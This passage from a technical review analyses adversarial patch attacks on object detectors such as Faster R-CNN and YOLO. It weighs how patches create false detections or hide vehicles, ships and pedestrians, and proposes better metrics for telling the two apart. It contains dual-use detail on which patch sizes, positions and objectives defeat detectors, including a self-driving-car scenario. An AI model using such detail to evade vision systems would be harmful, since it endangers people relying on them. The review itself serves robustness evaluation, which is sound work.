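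Lovisotto and colleagues tested digital patches at a fixed place in 100 COCO images. Smaller patches were less reliable. With both losses, a 48-pixel patch lowered mAP to 9.80% on the plain ResNet101 model but only to 34.88% on the plain ResNet50 model. The results may not extend to later detectors of the DETR family, because in many of them each query attends to only a few positions. The researchers expect other kinds of attention to be less vulnerable.

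### Using up the region proposals

Faster R-CNN keeps at most 300 proposals, so a patch that fills all 300 places with false proposals might hide an object without changing the object's features.

A rough estimate suggests that a small corner patch is unlikely to produce so many proposals. In the version with a 228-pixel receptive field, a 32-pixel-wide patch in the corner can affect about 81 positions, each with nine anchors, or about 730 anchors. If removing near-duplicates leaves one in ten, as it does for the image as a whole, about 70 proposals remain. A patch in the middle could affect about three times as many anchors. ResNet101, which Liu and colleagues used in most of their tests, has a much larger receptive field, so the estimate doesn't rule out this explanation for their results.

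Li and colleagues come closest to testing it. Another of their losses raises the scores of false boxes around the altered background and has no term for real objects. They describe false proposals outranking correct ones. This loss alone lowered the mAP of the five Faster R-CNN models by 10 to 14 points.

The drop could come from lost proposals, but it could also come from false detections in the final output, which lower precision. The same loss function lowered the mAP of eight one-stage detectors, which have no proposal limit, by 13 to 23 points. The comparison is imperfect because Li and colleagues allowed larger pixel changes for one-stage detectors and Faster R-CNN's second stage can reject false proposals. Still, it shows that a patch can lower mAP this much without using up any proposals.

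Raising the limit from 300 to 2,000 with the patch still in place would show why an object was missing. If the object reappeared, the limit had excluded it; otherwise, its own score had fallen.

### Low precision with almost unchanged recall

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, applied Lee and Kolter's objective to Faster R-CNN. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, attacked four models that were meant to find vehicles from above. One had trained only on COCO and found almost nothing even without a patch. The researchers had trained the other three further on these overhead images:

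- xView, satellite images with 60 classes of object;
- COWC, images taken from aircraft, with four classes of vehicle;
- OATML, drone images of a single class, a military vehicle called the HMMWV.

They trained a 160-pixel and a 320-pixel patch for each model, in most cases for 150,000 updates, to raise the loss on the model's own predictions for the clean image. They also pasted in untrained patches of random pixels to see how much damage came from covering part of the image. The table gives mAP and mAR on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

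| Patch | xView mAP | xView mAR | COWC mAP | COWC mAR | OATML mAP | OATML mAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 160 pixels, random | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 160 pixels, trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 320 pixels, random | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 320 pixels, trained | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

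On OATML, the larger trained patch reduced mAP from 0.71 to 0.02 but mAR only from 0.77 to 0.73. The random patch reduced mAR to 0.76. The detector probably still found nearly all the vehicles it had found before, but ranked many false boxes above them. If each picture had one vehicle and about 35 false boxes outranked it, mAP would fall to about 0.02 without any further loss of recall.

This is an inference from the two averages, and Hartnett and colleagues don't draw it themselves. The vehicles' confidence scores may still have fallen, because mAR counts a vehicle as found even if its box has a very low score. A patch that lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.1 would hide the vehicle from a user whose threshold is 0.5 without changing mAR.

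On COWC, the larger patch reduced both mAP and mAR to about zero, so the detector may have stopped detecting the cars. But the scoring counts only the 100 most confident boxes in each image, and a patch that produced more than 100 confident false boxes could push the correct ones out of the count. Patch size also matters, since even the random 320-pixel patch lowered mAR from 0.62 to 0.38. With the smaller trained patch, mAP fell by more than half while mAR fell only from 0.62 to 0.49, which again suggests more false detections than missed cars.

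If false boxes caused the fall in mAP in the OATML result, the patch produced many of them in a Faster R-CNN model without crowding the vehicles' own proposals out of the limited number the model keeps.

Hartnett and colleagues also plotted the four parts of the loss during training. The class loss rose the most. The objectness loss also rose substantially, and on OATML it rose about as much as the class loss. The proposal network's box loss hardly changed, while the second stage's box loss fell. So the patches didn't work mainly by moving boxes off real vehicles.

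The class and objectness losses rise when the detector misses a vehicle, but also when it reports one where there is only the patch. Since recall barely changed on OATML, false detections probably caused most of the rise in loss there. An untargeted objective, much like DPatch's targeted one, can thus fail to hide objects because the optimizer can satisfy it more easily by creating false detections.

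The patch's effect also depends on the images. Hartnett and colleagues show the xView model's detections on pictures from three collections, all containing the same kind of patch. In the xView pictures, the patch produced false detections and hid real objects. In the COWC pictures, it produced many false detections but didn't hide objects outside the patch. In the OATML pictures, it hid the vehicle only in some cases.

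### Printed patches in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues then printed patches and tested them on a property in the California desert. They attached some to the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground along its route, and filmed the Jeep with a drone, mostly from 400 feet. The main patches were 4 feet on each side. In 22 video sequences, the researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The detectors detected no objects on the patches and still detected the Jeep.

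When the researchers photographed the printed patches up close with a phone, the xView model reported many false objects on them but none on a plain white wall. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. These results narrow the problem to what happens between the printed sheet and the distant camera.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale is the cause. A pixel in xView covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a 160-pixel patch corresponds to a square 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the printed patch. In a digital demonstration, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. The apparent size of a patch changes by far more than that when it is filmed from a moving drone.

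However, the researchers had trained all but one of the patches without random changes in size, angle or brightness, which Lee and Kolter used to make their patch work in front of a webcam. They did resize the smaller xView patch by a factor of 0.5 to 2 during training, but it did no better in the desert. The test is good evidence that a patch trained at a single scale fails from the air, but weaker evidence against printed patches in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

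### A loss that penalizes every detection

An attacker who only wants to hide objects can keep the optimizer from producing false detections instead. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained patches to lower the objectness of YOLOv3's boxes on all three grids, without using any labels. A false detection on the patch raises this loss.

They measured success by comparing each image with a copy that had a plain white patch in the same place:

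$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_i^{\text{adv}}}{n_i^{\text{white}}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $n_i^{\text{adv}}$ and $n_i^{\text{white}}$ are the numbers of objects detected in image $i$ with the trained patch and the white patch. If the detector finds four objects with the white patch and one with the trained patch, the success rate for that image is 75%. Comparing with the white patch excludes objects that any square would hide by covering them. It doesn't fully separate effects on distant objects from effects on partly covered ones, because a trained pattern may affect an object it touches more than a white square does.

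Larger patches succeeded far more often. On eight test images of 416 × 416 pixels, patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels never exceeded a 50% success rate, while 100 × 100 patches exceeded 90%. A 100 × 100 patch covers 5.8% of the image, about nine times the share of DETR's input that Lovisotto and colleagues' largest patches covered.

Position mattered even more. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a 100-pixel patch in the centre of the image, and it succeeded 95% of the time in exactly that position. When they moved it by as little as one pixel, the rate fell to about 18%. Training at random positions raised the average to 72.1%, or 73.5% if the position also varied among the images in each update. The difference between those two averages is too small to mean much, since repeated runs with the same settings varied by up to 3.75 points.

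The patches trained only for changes of position hid no objects in front of a camera. Pavlitskaya and colleagues then also varied the colour, brightness, angle and size during training, which gave an average success rate of 56.1%. It is unclear from their description whether they measured this rate on printed patches or on COCO images with patches pasted in.

Hiding an object takes a suitable patch position as well as the right objective. With the same loss and detector, the success rate ranged from 18% to 95% across different patch positions in training and testing.

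### Distance and the choice of detector

Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, measured how an attack's success depends on the distance between the altered pixels and the target. They consider an attacker who alters a bench so that a self-driving car misses a stop sign, and who can later deny targeting the sign. In their main experiment, they chose two correctly detected, non-overlapping objects in COCO images and changed the pixels in one object's box to disrupt the detection of the other. They could set those pixels to any value an image can hold.

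Li and Shafto compared five detectors and several objectives adapted from TOG. Their vanishing attack removes only the chosen object from the label, while their untargeted attack raises the loss on the detector's original output. The odds below (successes per failure) follow from their published regression coefficients.

| Detector | Odds of a successful vanishing attack, compared with YOLOv3 | Odds of a successful untargeted attack, compared with a vanishing attack on the same detector |
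|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 0.19 |
| SSD | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| RetinaNet | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.15 | 0.96 |

On YOLOv3, the odds of success were about five times as high with the vanishing objective as with the untargeted one, but on Faster R-CNN the untargeted objective did better. The differences for RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN are small enough to be chance. An untargeted attack can also succeed by moving the target's box or changing its label, so the Faster R-CNN result doesn't prove that the untargeted objective hid more objects. But it shows that an objective designed for hiding doesn't have the same advantage on every detector.

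Li and Shafto expected two-stage detectors to be harder to attack because the attacker must change more parts of the loss at once. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN were more resistant than YOLOv3 and SSD, but so was RetinaNet, which has only one stage. Li and Shafto attribute RetinaNet's resistance to its training loss, which gives less weight to easy background examples. The image network may also explain the results, since the three resistant detectors all used ResNet50 with the same kind of multi-scale feature layers and the two vulnerable ones didn't. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

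Attacks succeeded more often when the altered object was closer to the target, for every detector and objective. Larger altered regions also raised the success rate in all but one case, and targets with low confidence were easier to disrupt in every case. When Li and Shafto chose targets with a confidence below 0.5 that were close to a large altered object, vanishing attacks succeeded over 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and over 70% on SSD.

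In another experiment, the attack altered an arbitrary square next to the target instead of a real object. Vanishing attacks on YOLOv3 and SSD succeeded almost every time if the square's sides were more than half the length of the image and the gap to the target was below 5% of that length. A square that size takes up about a quarter of the picture, far more than a sign on a pavement would. Under the same conditions, untargeted attacks on RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN succeeded more than 25% of the time.

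These attacks are also easier than a real attack because Li and Shafto optimized the pixels separately for each image. The five detectors they tested date from 2015 to 2018, so the ranking is weak evidence of how current models would compare.

### What false people did to the other classes

Li and colleagues ran one test close to the original question about targeted patches. They changed their false-detection loss to reward only false person detections in the background, with no reward for hiding or relabelling real objects, and applied it to the eight one-stage detectors.

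The mAP fell by 2 to 8 points when the loss targeted the "person" class, compared with 13 to 23 when it accepted false objects of any class. But mAP doesn't measure how often a false person appeared. False people lower the precision of only the "person" class, which is one of 80 in COCO, so they can't reduce mAP by more than 1.25 points however many there are. The smaller drop therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a targeted false detection is harder to produce.

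All eight detectors lost more than that, from 1.9 points for the two SSD models to 7.9 for YOLOv2. The rest of the loss must come from the other 79 classes. The attack may have made the detectors miss, misplace or relabel some real objects, or report false objects of other classes. Even if missed objects account for all of it, the side effect was modest. YOLOv3's mAP, for example, fell from 49.0% to 44.8%.

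## What the published measurements can and cannot show

Mean average precision (mAP) averages a detector's scores across classes, so false detections of people barely affect it when there are 80 classes. With fewer classes, they can lower it sharply even if the patch hides no real objects. A researcher who reports only mAP therefore can't show whether a patch created false detections or hid real objects.

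### One score for two kinds of error

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images with 80 classes, a perfect detector finds every real object and reports nothing else, so its mAP is 1.000. The target class has 100 real objects in the set. An attacker pastes a patch into every image, and the detector now reports one false object of the target class per image, each with a higher confidence than any real object of that class. It still finds all the real objects.

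The scorer meets the 1,000 false boxes first. Precision is 1/1,001 after the first correct box and climbs to 100/1,100 after the last. That final value counts at every recall level, so the AP for this class is 0.091. The other 79 classes still have an AP of 1, which gives

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{79 + 0.091}{80} = 0.989$$

The attack succeeded in every image and lowered the detector's mAP by about 0.011. The table shows the same calculation for detectors with 20 classes and with one class, and for two other patches.

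| What the patch does | Real objects found | mAP, 80 classes | mAP, 20 classes | mAP, 1 class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one false detection per image, ranked above all real objects | 100% | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.091 |
| Adds one false detection per image, ranked below all real objects | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hides half the objects of every class | 50% | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

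False detections that rank below all the real objects leave AP unchanged, because they enter the calculation only after recall has reached 1. They can still matter to a user. If the real buses score 0.9 and the false ones 0.6, a system with a threshold of 0.5 reports both.

A single-class detector can therefore have an mAP of 0.09 and still find every real object. This seems to have happened with the drone images of one military vehicle, where mAP collapsed but recall hardly changed. In the DPatch results, the "tv" patch reduced the mAP of a 20-class detector almost to zero. False televisions alone could have lowered it by at most about 5%, so the patch must also have reduced average precision for the other 19 classes.

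### Eleven recall levels and the value 9.09

Some of the AP values that Liu and colleagues printed offer a clue to what happened. The official scoring for Pascal VOC 2007, their test set, averaged precision over eleven recall levels:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} \max_{r' \ge r} P(r')$$

where $P(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$. The first level is a recall of 0, so even one correct box counts towards it. If the detector finds fewer than a tenth of the objects in a class, the other ten levels contribute nothing, and AP is one eleventh of the best precision reached anywhere in the list. A correct box at the very top gives 1/11, or 9.09%. If the best precision is 1/2, AP is 4.55%, and the next values in the series are 3.03%, 2.27%, 1.82%, 1.52% and 1.30%.

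All seven values appear in the tables of Liu and colleagues. With the "tv" patch on Faster R-CNN, dogs, people and sofas each have an AP of 9.09%. With the patch trained on YOLO, the AP is 4.55% for cars, 3.03% for cows and sofas, 2.27% for planes and boats, and 1.52% for buses, trains and televisions. This suggests that they used the eleven-level formula and that only the first level contributed to the AP for these classes. They don't describe their scoring, so this is an inference, but so many matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

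(The 0.091 in the worked example is also 1/11, but only because that example has 100 real objects and 1,000 false ones. Real classes differ in size, so false detections alone wouldn't give dogs, people and sofas the same AP.)

If the inference is right, Faster R-CNN correctly labelled and located fewer than a tenth of the dogs, people and sofas when the "tv" patch was present, which the averages don't show. It could have found more only if its precision was so low that it rounded to zero, which would take more than 2,000 false boxes for every correct one. So the patch prevented most of the detector's correct detections in these classes, although the values can't show whether the detector missed the objects, mislabelled them or misplaced their boxes.

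The same arithmetic makes small differences in these tables nearly meaningless. One correct box at the top of the list can raise a class's AP from 0% to 9.09%. The eleven-level formula also overstates performance when a detector misses half of all objects. In the example where the patch hides that many, precision stays at 1 for six of the eleven levels, so mAP is 0.545.

### Boxes that break up or slip

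Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that mAP also exaggerates how well patches hide people from self-driving cars. A patch may cause a detector to replace one good box around a pedestrian with several partial boxes, or with a single box around the upper body. If no box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true one, the scorer records a missed person and one or more false detections, even though a car would probably still brake.

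The usual attack success rate has the same weakness. It is the share of real objects without a correct box, and "correct" again means an IoU of at least 0.5. Cao and colleagues propose a "practical attack success rate" instead:

$$\text{PASR} = \frac{\text{images in which at least one person overlaps no detected box}}{\text{images in which the detector found a person without the patch}}$$

Even a slight overlap between a box and the person counts as a failed attack on that person. The table gives some of the paper's results for patches trained on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. AdvTshirt and T-SEA are earlier attacks, and P³A is the paper's own.

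| Patch | mAP (%) | Attack success rate (%) | PASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 82.5 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| AdvTshirt | 62.9 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| P³A | 27.0 | 52.6 | 47.5 |

T-SEA is a stronger attack than AdvTshirt when judged by mAP. But T-SEA made a person vanish completely at a rate only 3 percentage points higher than random pixels did, while AdvTshirt's rate was 22 points higher than that of random pixels. P³A and AdvTshirt differ by 36 points in mAP but by less than 3 points in PASR. These comparisons are good evidence that mAP can rank attacks in the wrong order if the aim is to make people disappear.

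PASR counts an attack as successful on an image if the detector misses even one person. If an image contains five people and the detector independently misses each with a probability of 5%, it will miss at least one in 23% of such images. This helps explain why random pixels score between 16% and 23% across the eight detectors in the comparison. PASR also counts a person as found if a box of any class overlaps them, so a false bus that touches a pedestrian would count as finding the pedestrian. And because PASR doesn't count false detections, it can't measure a creation attack.

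Cao and colleagues place their patches on the people they want to hide, so their results don't show how a patch affects objects some distance away from it. In one test, they attached patches printed on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. With the P³A patch, YOLOv4-tiny lost the pedestrian for 2.3 seconds in a row, compared with at most 0.4 seconds for three earlier patches. When the same person held a blank sheet, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9. The blank sheet is a useful control, but the test was small, with one pedestrian standing still.

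*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to AP. It tested 11 defences on 94 kinds of patches and found that the AP of the attacked object tracked a defence's performance well, whereas how accurately the defence located the patch did not. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet left attackers with the lowest success rate. This is a good reason not to judge a defence by how well it finds patches. But it doesn't answer the criticism of AP, because the paper measured performance by the attack success rate, which normally depends on the same IoU threshold.

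### Counting each error separately

Armory, a software library for testing attacks and defences, reports false detections and lost objects separately. According to Armory's *metrics package*, the default settings ignore boxes with a confidence of 0.5 or less and then calculate:

- the true positive rate, the share of real objects that have a box with the right label and an IoU above 0.5;
- the misclassification rate, the share that have such a box with the wrong label;
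- the disappearance rate, the share that have neither;
- hallucinations, the number of boxes per image with an IoU below 0.5 against every real object.

The library's published results include Lee and Kolter's attack, under the name Robust DPatch. The table gives the results for colour images without a defence. The 20-image results come from an older version of Armory.

| Images and patch | mAP | Real objects found (%) | False boxes per image |
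|---|---|---|---|
| 20 images, no patch | 0.79 | 82 | 4.1 |
| 20 images, Robust DPatch | 0.72 | 65 | 4.8 |
| 25 images, no patch | 0.74 | 80 | 3.6 |
| 25 images, Robust DPatch | 0.32 | 78 | 30.3 |
| 25 images, Adversarial Patch, targeted | 0.60 | 68 | 71.2 |
| 25 images, Adversarial Patch | 0.00 | 0 | 100.0 |

The two Robust DPatch results follow the same pattern as the worked example. On the 20 images, mAP fell by 0.07, while the share of real objects detected fell by 17 percentage points. On the 25 images, mAP fell by 0.42, but the share of real objects detected fell by 2 points and the detector reported about 27 more false boxes per image. Anyone who read only the mAP column would wrongly conclude that the attack hid far more objects in the second case.

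mAP may have stayed high on the 20 images because it also counts real objects whose confidence has fallen below 0.5, which the true positive rate leaves out.

The results depend on which images are tested. Armory's 25-image set is called "test_hallucination", which suggests that the developers chose scenes where patches tend to create false objects. On another 25 images, called "test_disappearance", Robust DPatch reduced the share of objects found from 72% to 64% and raised the number of false boxes from 5.4 to 8.1. Both sets are too small to give a reliable estimate of how the attack performs in general.

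The targeted patch is the most relevant to the dispute over DPatch. It added about 68 false boxes per image, far more than Robust DPatch, yet mAP was almost twice as high as with Robust DPatch. If most of the false boxes had the same label, they would have lowered the AP of only one class, but Armory doesn't break these results down by class. The share of real objects detected also fell by 12 percentage points, and by 22 points on the "test_disappearance" images. The results don't show whether the patch overlapped the missed objects, or how many objects the detector would have missed with a random patch.

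In the last row of the table, the detector reported exactly 100.0 false boxes per image on average and found no real objects. Such a round number suggests that the detector could report at most 100 boxes per image and that false ones took every slot, as may have happened in the COWC images. This would resemble the crowding-out that Liu and colleagues describe, except that it would happen in the final list instead of among the region proposals and take 100 confident false boxes instead of one. Raising the limit would test this explanation.

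The criticism by Cao and colleagues also partly applies to Armory's counts. A box that shifts off a pedestrian still counts as a hallucination, and the pedestrian as a disappearance. The hallucination count also covers the whole image, so it can't show how many false boxes lie on the patch. For targeted attacks, Armory's *Measurement Overview* describes calculating each metric twice, once against the true labels and once against the attacker's. Reporting both results would make it much easier to distinguish creating false detections from hiding real objects.

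Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, give a smaller example of separate counts. They attacked a YOLOv5 model that finds ships in radar images and reported both the false negative rate (the share of ships missed) and the number of false positives per image.

| Patch | mAP (%) | Ships missed (%) | False positives per image |
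|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 4.0 | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 90.4 | 6.5 | 0.052 |
| Robust DPatch | 92.2 | 8.7 | 0.143 |
| Brown and colleagues' patch, adapted | 64.0 | 30.4 | 0.668 |
| Their own attack | 37.2 | 41.3 | 1.021 |

DPatch lowered mAP slightly more than Robust DPatch did, but Robust DPatch caused more errors of both kinds. The rankings can differ because mAP covers all confidence levels, while the error rates depend on a single threshold, which Zhang, Qin and Wang don't state. The difference in mAP between the two attacks is also only slightly larger than the discrepancy in the clean mAP, which they give as 97.9% in their table and 96.7% in their text.

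The sample size is also uncertain. The reported test set has 100 images, but 0.043 false positives per image would then give 4.3 in a single run, which is not a whole number, so the figures probably average several runs or cover more images. The DPatch and Robust DPatch patches measured 120 × 120 pixels in a 256 × 256 image, or 22% of its area, and were placed at random positions where they could cover ships. Without a random patch for comparison, the extra misses of 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points could come entirely from covered ships. The study's own attack acts directly on the ships, so its results can't show whether a patch can hide them from a distance.

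### What a TIDE breakdown could add

*TIDE* splits a fall in AP into its causes. The toolbox corrects one type of error at a time, recalculates AP, and uses the increase as the measure of that error's effect. It measures the effect of false positives by deleting every false box, and that of false negatives by counting only the real objects the detector found.

This works well when a patch causes only one type of error. In the example with 1,000 false detections of the target class, deleting the false boxes raises that class's AP from 0.091 to 1, and correcting the false negatives changes nothing. If the patch instead hides half the objects and creates no false detections, only correcting the false negatives raises AP, from 0.5 to 1.

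The weights become misleading when both errors occur. Suppose the patch adds the 1,000 false detections and also hides 50 of the 100 real objects. The best precision is now 50/1,050, up to a recall of 0.5, so AP is 0.024. Deleting the false boxes would raise AP to 0.5, a gain of 0.476, while correcting the false negatives would raise it only to 0.048, a gain of 0.024. The missed objects therefore look about 20 times less important than the false boxes, although the patch has hidden half of the real objects. A plain count of lost objects would show that loss directly, regardless of the number of false boxes.

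TIDE's finer categories would still help classify the fragments that Cao and colleagues describe, because they separate a misplaced box on a real object from a detection where there is no object. Armory lists a TIDE version of mAP among its metrics, but its published patch results don't include it.

The name of a TIDE error category doesn't identify which part of the detector caused the error. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, found that the errors TIDE labels as localization errors came mainly from the part of the detector that classifies boxes. This fits Cao and colleagues' explanation that if a patch lowers the score of the best box around a person, a worse box with a moderate score can survive non-maximum suppression in its place.

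### What each study measured

The table lists what the main patch studies and Armory's results show about false detections at the patch and suppression elsewhere in the image.

| Study | False detections at the patch | Suppression of objects the patch doesn't touch |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No count | mAP only, mixed with other errors |
| Lee and Kolter | No count | mAP only; webcam test without a count |
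| Eykholt and colleagues, false signs | Share of video frames | No measurement |
| Zhao and colleagues, false signs | Share of video frames | No measurement |
| Braunegg and colleagues | Share of photographed patches | No measurement |
| Saha and colleagues | Left out of the score | AP of objects away from the patch |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Left out of the score | mAP, mixed with other errors |
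| Hartnett and colleagues | Example images only | Recall, including objects the patch covers |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | No count | Lost detections, including objects the patch touches |
| Li and Shafto | No count | Success rate against a chosen object |
| Na and colleagues, creating patches | Rate for the target class | Recall, including objects the patch touches |
| Cao and colleagues | No count | No measurement; patches lie on the people |
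| Zhang, Qin and Wang | False positives anywhere in the image | Missed ships, including any under the patch |
| Armory | False boxes anywhere in the image | Lost objects, wherever they are |

None of these papers reports both how often the false object appears on the patch and how many objects outside the patch the detector stops detecting. Na and colleagues come closest, and would only need to calculate recall separately for products away from the patch.

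### The minimum report

Two rates at a fixed confidence threshold would settle whether a given patch creates, hides or does both:

$$C = \frac{\text{images with a target-class box on the patch}}{\text{all images}}$$

$$S = \frac{\text{untouched real objects detected without the patch but lost with it}}{\text{untouched real objects detected without the patch}}$$

The researcher would run the detector on each image without a patch and with the trained patch, and count only objects that the patch doesn't touch. The researcher should count relabelled objects and slipped boxes separately, so that $S$ includes only objects the detector no longer reports in any form. The threshold should be the one the system uses in practice, and the limit on the number of boxes high enough that false ones can't displace real ones.

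Both rates also need two controls of the same size and in the same position as the trained patch, one of which is a patch of random pixels. In Na and colleagues' hiding attack on snacks, trained patches placed on the products made Faster R-CNN stop detecting 74% to 82% of them, depending on the starting pattern, but random noise alone made it stop detecting 66%. For YOLOv5, the figures were about 91% with the trained patches and 34% with noise. The same success rate can therefore be due to an effective pattern on one detector and mostly to covering the object on another.

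The other control is a printed picture of the target object. It shows how much the optimization adds to $C$ and whether a detector loses other objects merely because it has recognized a new one. If $C$ is high for the trained patch and $S$ is no higher than for the controls, the patch creates a false detection without hiding real objects. If $S$ is much higher than for both controls, the trained pattern itself is hiding objects away from the patch.
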